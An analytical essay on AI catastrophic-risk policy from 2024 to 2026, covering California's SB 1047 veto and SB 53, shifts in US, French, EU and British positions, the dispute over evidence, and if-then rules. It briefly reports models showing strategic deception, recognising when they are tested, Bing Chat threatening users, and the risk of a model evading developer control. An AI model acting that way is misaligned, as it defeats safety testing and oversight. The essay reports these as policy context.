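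These objections imply different changes to the bill. A law should cover more models if small ones may be as dangerous as large ones, but fewer uses if strict standards for basic functions are a mistake. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a statement published by the California State Senate that by the governor's account it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence.

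It is unclear what evidence would have satisfied Newsom. He accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, so he can't have meant evidence from past ones. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his plan for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, which suggests he wanted a forecast based on measured capabilities. The bill would have supplied some of the data for that forecast by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

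Some evidence also suggests that economic interests mattered. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Google thanked him after the veto. He chose Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to lead the work on new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reports that Li had publicly opposed the bill as harmful to American innovation and that her AI start-up had raised $230 million.

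Newsom's appeal to science may still have been sincere. In the month before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen AI bills on what he called "specific, known risks", so he had no general objection to regulating AI. A governor who required strong evidence before regulating would also sign laws on familiar harms and call for further study of unprecedented ones.

### The milder law of 2025

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as much narrower than the vetoed one.

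| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Large developers publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk |
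| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million |

The law nonetheless targets catastrophic AI risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which outsiders could not otherwise see.

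Legislators had softened the bill in response to opposition. They dropped a requirement for audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Anthropic supported the bill, while the industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

Evidence of danger had also grown since the veto, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which presented the work Newsom had commissioned from Li and two other scholars. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were necessary. Models from many companies had shown signs of strategic deception, and new evidence suggested that models could often tell when they were being tested. The Office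 of the Governor of California presented SB 53 as a response to the report's recommendations (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

But SB 53 kept the compute threshold that Newsom had criticised a year earlier. He evidently didn't consider the flaw disqualifying, though he could reasonably have thought it mattered less for a duty to publish documents than for a ban on releasing a model. Newsom asked for less evidence when the measure was less burdensome, which is consistent with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Solution aversion would also make a milder law easier to accept. Because the evidence grew while the bill became weaker, nobody can tell whether he would have signed SB 53 in 2024 or SB 1047 in 2025.

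### Washington, Paris, Brussels and London

The United States gave up an instrument that was already in force. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, and Donald Trump revoked it after taking office in January 2025. Casper and colleagues warned that this might permanently stall a proposed Commerce Department rule on reporting models and computing power. Of all the decisions, this one best supports the ideological explanation, because the president had changed while the instrument was the same and the evidence of danger was growing.

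Kraus (2025) collects the new administration's reasons in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*. In Paris in early 2025, Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and said restrictions would paralyse a promising technology. The White House wrote in its AI plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Kraus also points to competition with China and a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a cover for left-wing social policy.

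Much of this has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Trump administration disliked rules on misinformation and diversity, and European fines on American companies. Biden's order covered many subjects besides large training runs, so Trump could repeal it without forming any view on the duty to report them. But the administration could have kept that duty when it repealed the rest.

France is a harder case for all three explanations. Emmanuel Macron's government proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared, leading scientists had warned of extinction, and the French AI company Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's founders, Cédric O, had been Macron's minister for digital affairs and warned that high compliance costs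 "could kill Mistral". French support for regulation fell as the evidence and the instruments improved. Macron had long favoured start-ups, but his government changed its position on these rules only after France had a company to protect.

The EU adopted the rules despite opposition from the governments of its largest economies, and they have applied since August 2025. But Europe became more hesitant about other AI regulation in the first half of 2025, when the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the AI Act.

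Britain kept putting off AI legislation. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues thought a draft might appear within a few months, but in August Kraus described the government as still delaying, although it had published a plan for AI's economic opportunities. By then Labour had been in office for a year, so the reluctance to legislate had outlasted the Conservative government. Officials can't have lacked expertise, because Britain had one of the first government institutes for testing frontier models, and they had the EU's law to copy. Both parties may have delayed because they hoped AI would bring growth, or because they wanted to avoid a law that new technology would soon make obsolete.

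### The dispute over evidence

Newsom's veto coincided with a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy". In a letter opposing SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and other Californian members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other technology. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy" against it.

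In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues take a broader view of evidence, which includes forecasts, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. The example makes their case look a little stronger than it is, because physicists understood nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands how people might lose control of an AI system. But it does show that it is unreasonable to require that people be harmed before a risk counts as proven.

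Like Casado, Bommasani and colleagues want officials to concentrate on marginal risk, but they reach a different conclusion. Because the evidence is inconclusive, they want policies that produce more of it, such as public disclosure by companies, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm.

#### Who controls the evidence

Casper and colleagues object that a high evidence threshold favours familiar, measurable harms and also gives power to the companies that hold the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Companies also have a reason not to investigate, because lawyers advise them against writing down dangers that an opponent could use in court. If a government won't act without evidence, the companies it might regulate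 can influence when it acts.

Independent research is only a partial answer. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money or a job from a big technology company. They also report that five of the 17 researchers who called for a high standard of evidence had business interests that their article did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

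#### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues print three quotations without attribution to show how old the demand for evidence is. They come from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer opposing climate action, and Lofgren's letter. All three ask for better evidence before government acts, and it is hard to match each one to its source.

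The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because an honest sceptic would use the same words. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to a very large number of deaths, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. Nobody had observed an AI catastrophe by 2024. Climate change is a closer comparison, since scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it.

Bommasani and colleagues draw on the same history, using the tobacco and oil industries to argue that outsiders should be able to check what companies say about safety. They expressly avoid suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. Many AI companies have published safety frameworks that specify which test results would make them take precautions, but it is uncertain whether they will follow these frameworks when doing so is expensive.

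#### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues answer the demand for evidence with 15 goals for regulation. In summary, governments would:

- set up an institute to study AI risks, and make developers register frontier models and describe their scale and intended uses;
- make developers assess the risks, commission an independent assessment, plan how to reduce the risks and monitor models after release;
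- make them document their security, their computing power and any procedures for shutting models down;
- give officials the full documents and the public an edited version, and let courts compare a developer's practices with those of its competitors;
- require labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

None of these goals depends on any particular risk being real. Casper and colleagues expect them to cost little, because most involve paperwork and the largest developers have already promised to do some of the more demanding work.

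Critics can reply that early rules tend to outlast the guesses they were based on. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A duty to document AI models could become just as outdated. It could also lead to stricter regulation, which companies have reason to fear. Casper and colleagues respond that if new information persuades a democracy to regulate, evidence-based policy has worked.

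Their answer is convincing for registers and incident reports. It is weaker for having courts compare companies' precautions, which does more than collect information, because a company that fell behind its competitors could lose a lawsuit. Winter and Bullock mainly oppose early limits on AI development and speak well of the transparency laws in California and New York. The two sides are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. California's SB 53, which followed Bommasani and colleagues' advice, meets about half of Casper and colleagues' 15 goals for the largest developers. The serious disagreement is over bans, licences and liability.

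### The evidence dilemma and if-then rules

The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, they may be unprepared when AI suddenly improves, or too late to prevent the harm.

If-then rules are meant to get around the dilemma by setting the response before the evidence arrives. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, then precaution Y must be in place. Suppose a model could replace an expert adviser on making biological weapons. The developer could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and would have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If no model ever reaches that point, companies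 have to do little more than write a plan and run the tests. People can agree on how to respond to a danger even if they disagree about whether it will ever appear.

Advance agreement also saves time. Transformer imagines a law that takes another 24 months after a model has crossed a danger line. IFP, an American think tank, cites data showing that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every seven months. Over 24 months that is

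2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 11

If a government started legislating when a model crossed the threshold, models would be able to handle tasks about 11 times as long by the time it had a law.

Someone still has to enforce the rule. Companies could promise to follow their own rules, governments could require companies to write rules and follow them, or officials could write the rules themselves. SB 1047 took the second approach, which Transformer prefers because nobody yet knows enough to set the details in law. SB 53 does much the same for large developers, but it doesn't say how strict their rules must be, so a company can comply by setting a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach.

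If-then rules also depend on tests that can detect the capability. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, the condition may be met without anyone noticing.

### The events of 2026

One of these conditions is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI development. It applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. Officials had often refused to act on forecasts of this kind, but Anthropic had written the rule itself and had more control over the consequences than a regulated company would.

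Outsiders could check only part of the case. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated on 5 November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Public data had been much less clear. IFP noted that in August, independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own benchmarks did.

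Casper and colleagues' worry about who controls the evidence therefore applies even when a company acts in good faith. If publishing the best evidence would accelerate the danger, it can't be made public, but officials could still see it in confidence. A government without the legal power to demand that evidence has to rely on the company to share it voluntarily.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP examined their reasoning and found good evidence that AI was taking over more AI research, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous this would be and whether pacing was the right response. It still favoured preparing, and proposed turning "pacing" into an if-then rule. Officials would identify the riskiest kinds of automated research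 and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses for existing models.

The Trump administration also became more active. On 29 September 2026 the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 a year earlier. Trump had repealed a reporting duty and was now asking for something more demanding, which is hard to reconcile with an ideology that rules out any action on AI safety. But a company can break a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. Wiener had made the same complaint after the veto of SB 1047, saying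 that such commitments "rarely work out well for the public".

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposals included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself.

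Critics of licensing had raised a similar suspicion in 2023. But a mandatory wait would also slow down Anthropic, and a rule that benefits a company can still make people safer. Sacks's charge is about Amodei's motives and doesn't settle whether the rules would reduce the risk. Unlike the objections of earlier years, it doesn't depend on the danger being distant or on nobody knowing what to do.

### Is political will now the bottleneck?

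Some advocates think governments now lack only political will, because most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. On this view, advocates should spend less effort on research and more on persuading officials.

IFP alone makes 23 proposals, chosen partly because they would cost little or bring other benefits if the danger proved small. One would give the federal centre that tests AI models at least $84 million a year. Winter and Bullock go further and want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers, while avoiding early regulation of the technology. They argue that building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will regulate badly and in a hurry. Their case for almost unlimited spending would justify almost any project, a weakness it shares with break-even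 analysis, but their case for starting early doesn't depend on it.

The advocates are probably right about cheap national measures. A government that wants incident reporting, whistleblower protection or a well-funded testing centre can copy an existing model. California and the EU, for example, both require incident reports.

An international agreement to slow AI development would require countries to check that their rivals were complying, and the technology for that still isn't ready. IFP therefore recommends prototypes, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. Governments with the political will could fund this work, but they would still need the technology to negotiate an agreement. It is also unclear whether limits on AI would help or do harm. Winter and Bullock doubt that limits in democracies would reduce the long-term risk if authoritarian states continued development.

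Persuading policymakers may not be enough to secure even the least burdensome measures, because they can believe in a risk and still give priority to a domestic industry. Newsom accepted the danger and still vetoed SB 1047. French ministers had already heard the warnings of 2023 when they turned against binding rules.

### What this says about ideology, and about the years before 2023

In the following cases, evidence of the danger grew over the period, but governments responded very differently.

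| Case | Leadership | Instrument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2022 to 2023 | Same president | Binding rules under negotiation | Withdrew its support |
| California, 2024 to 2025 | Same governor | Became milder | Vetoed the first version and signed the second |
| Britain, 2023 to 2025 | New party | Available to copy | Delayed legislation |
| United States, 2023 to 2025 | New president | Already in force | Repealed it |
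| United States, 2025 to 2026 | Same president | Voluntary commitments | Signed an accord with companies |

Better evidence and a usable instrument were therefore not enough to produce binding rules. The American repeal fits the ideological explanation, since a change of president reversed the policy. The other cases fit it less well. Britain kept delaying after its governing party changed, while France and California changed their positions under the same leaders. Commitment to a national industry, which politicians of many parties share, explains more of the cases in the table than a division between left and right. That commitment influenced what governments were willing to do, though whether to call it an ideology is partly a matter of definition.

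These motives may not have applied before 2023, when AI companies had less to lose from regulation and less money for lobbying. When Obama's staff wrote about AI in 2016, Mistral, Anthropic and ChatGPT did not exist. By August 2025, OpenAI claimed over $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. A government that protects a large industry in 2025 might have accepted a reporting duty in 2018, when the duty would have affected a handful of research laboratories.

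American legislators showed little partisan division over AI in the early years, and some Republicans' hostility to "AI safety" grew out of later arguments about misinformation and diversity. Officials also had few detailed proposals to reject at the time. Politicians may not discover that they dislike a measure until somebody drafts it, so the opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show that the same people were already resisting such laws in 2018.

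The most useful comparisons involve leaders who held office in both periods. Trump's first administration told agencies in 2020 to consider not regulating AI and left general AI out of its guidance, and his second repealed the reporting duty in 2025. This consistency makes it more likely that political commitments already influenced policy in 2020, though the 2026 accord suggests they were never absolute. Macron's record is evidence against such early commitments in France, because his government was more willing to regulate general-purpose models before it had a national champion. Obama's administration can't be compared in this way because it left office six years before anyone drew up a detailed plan for regulating frontier models.
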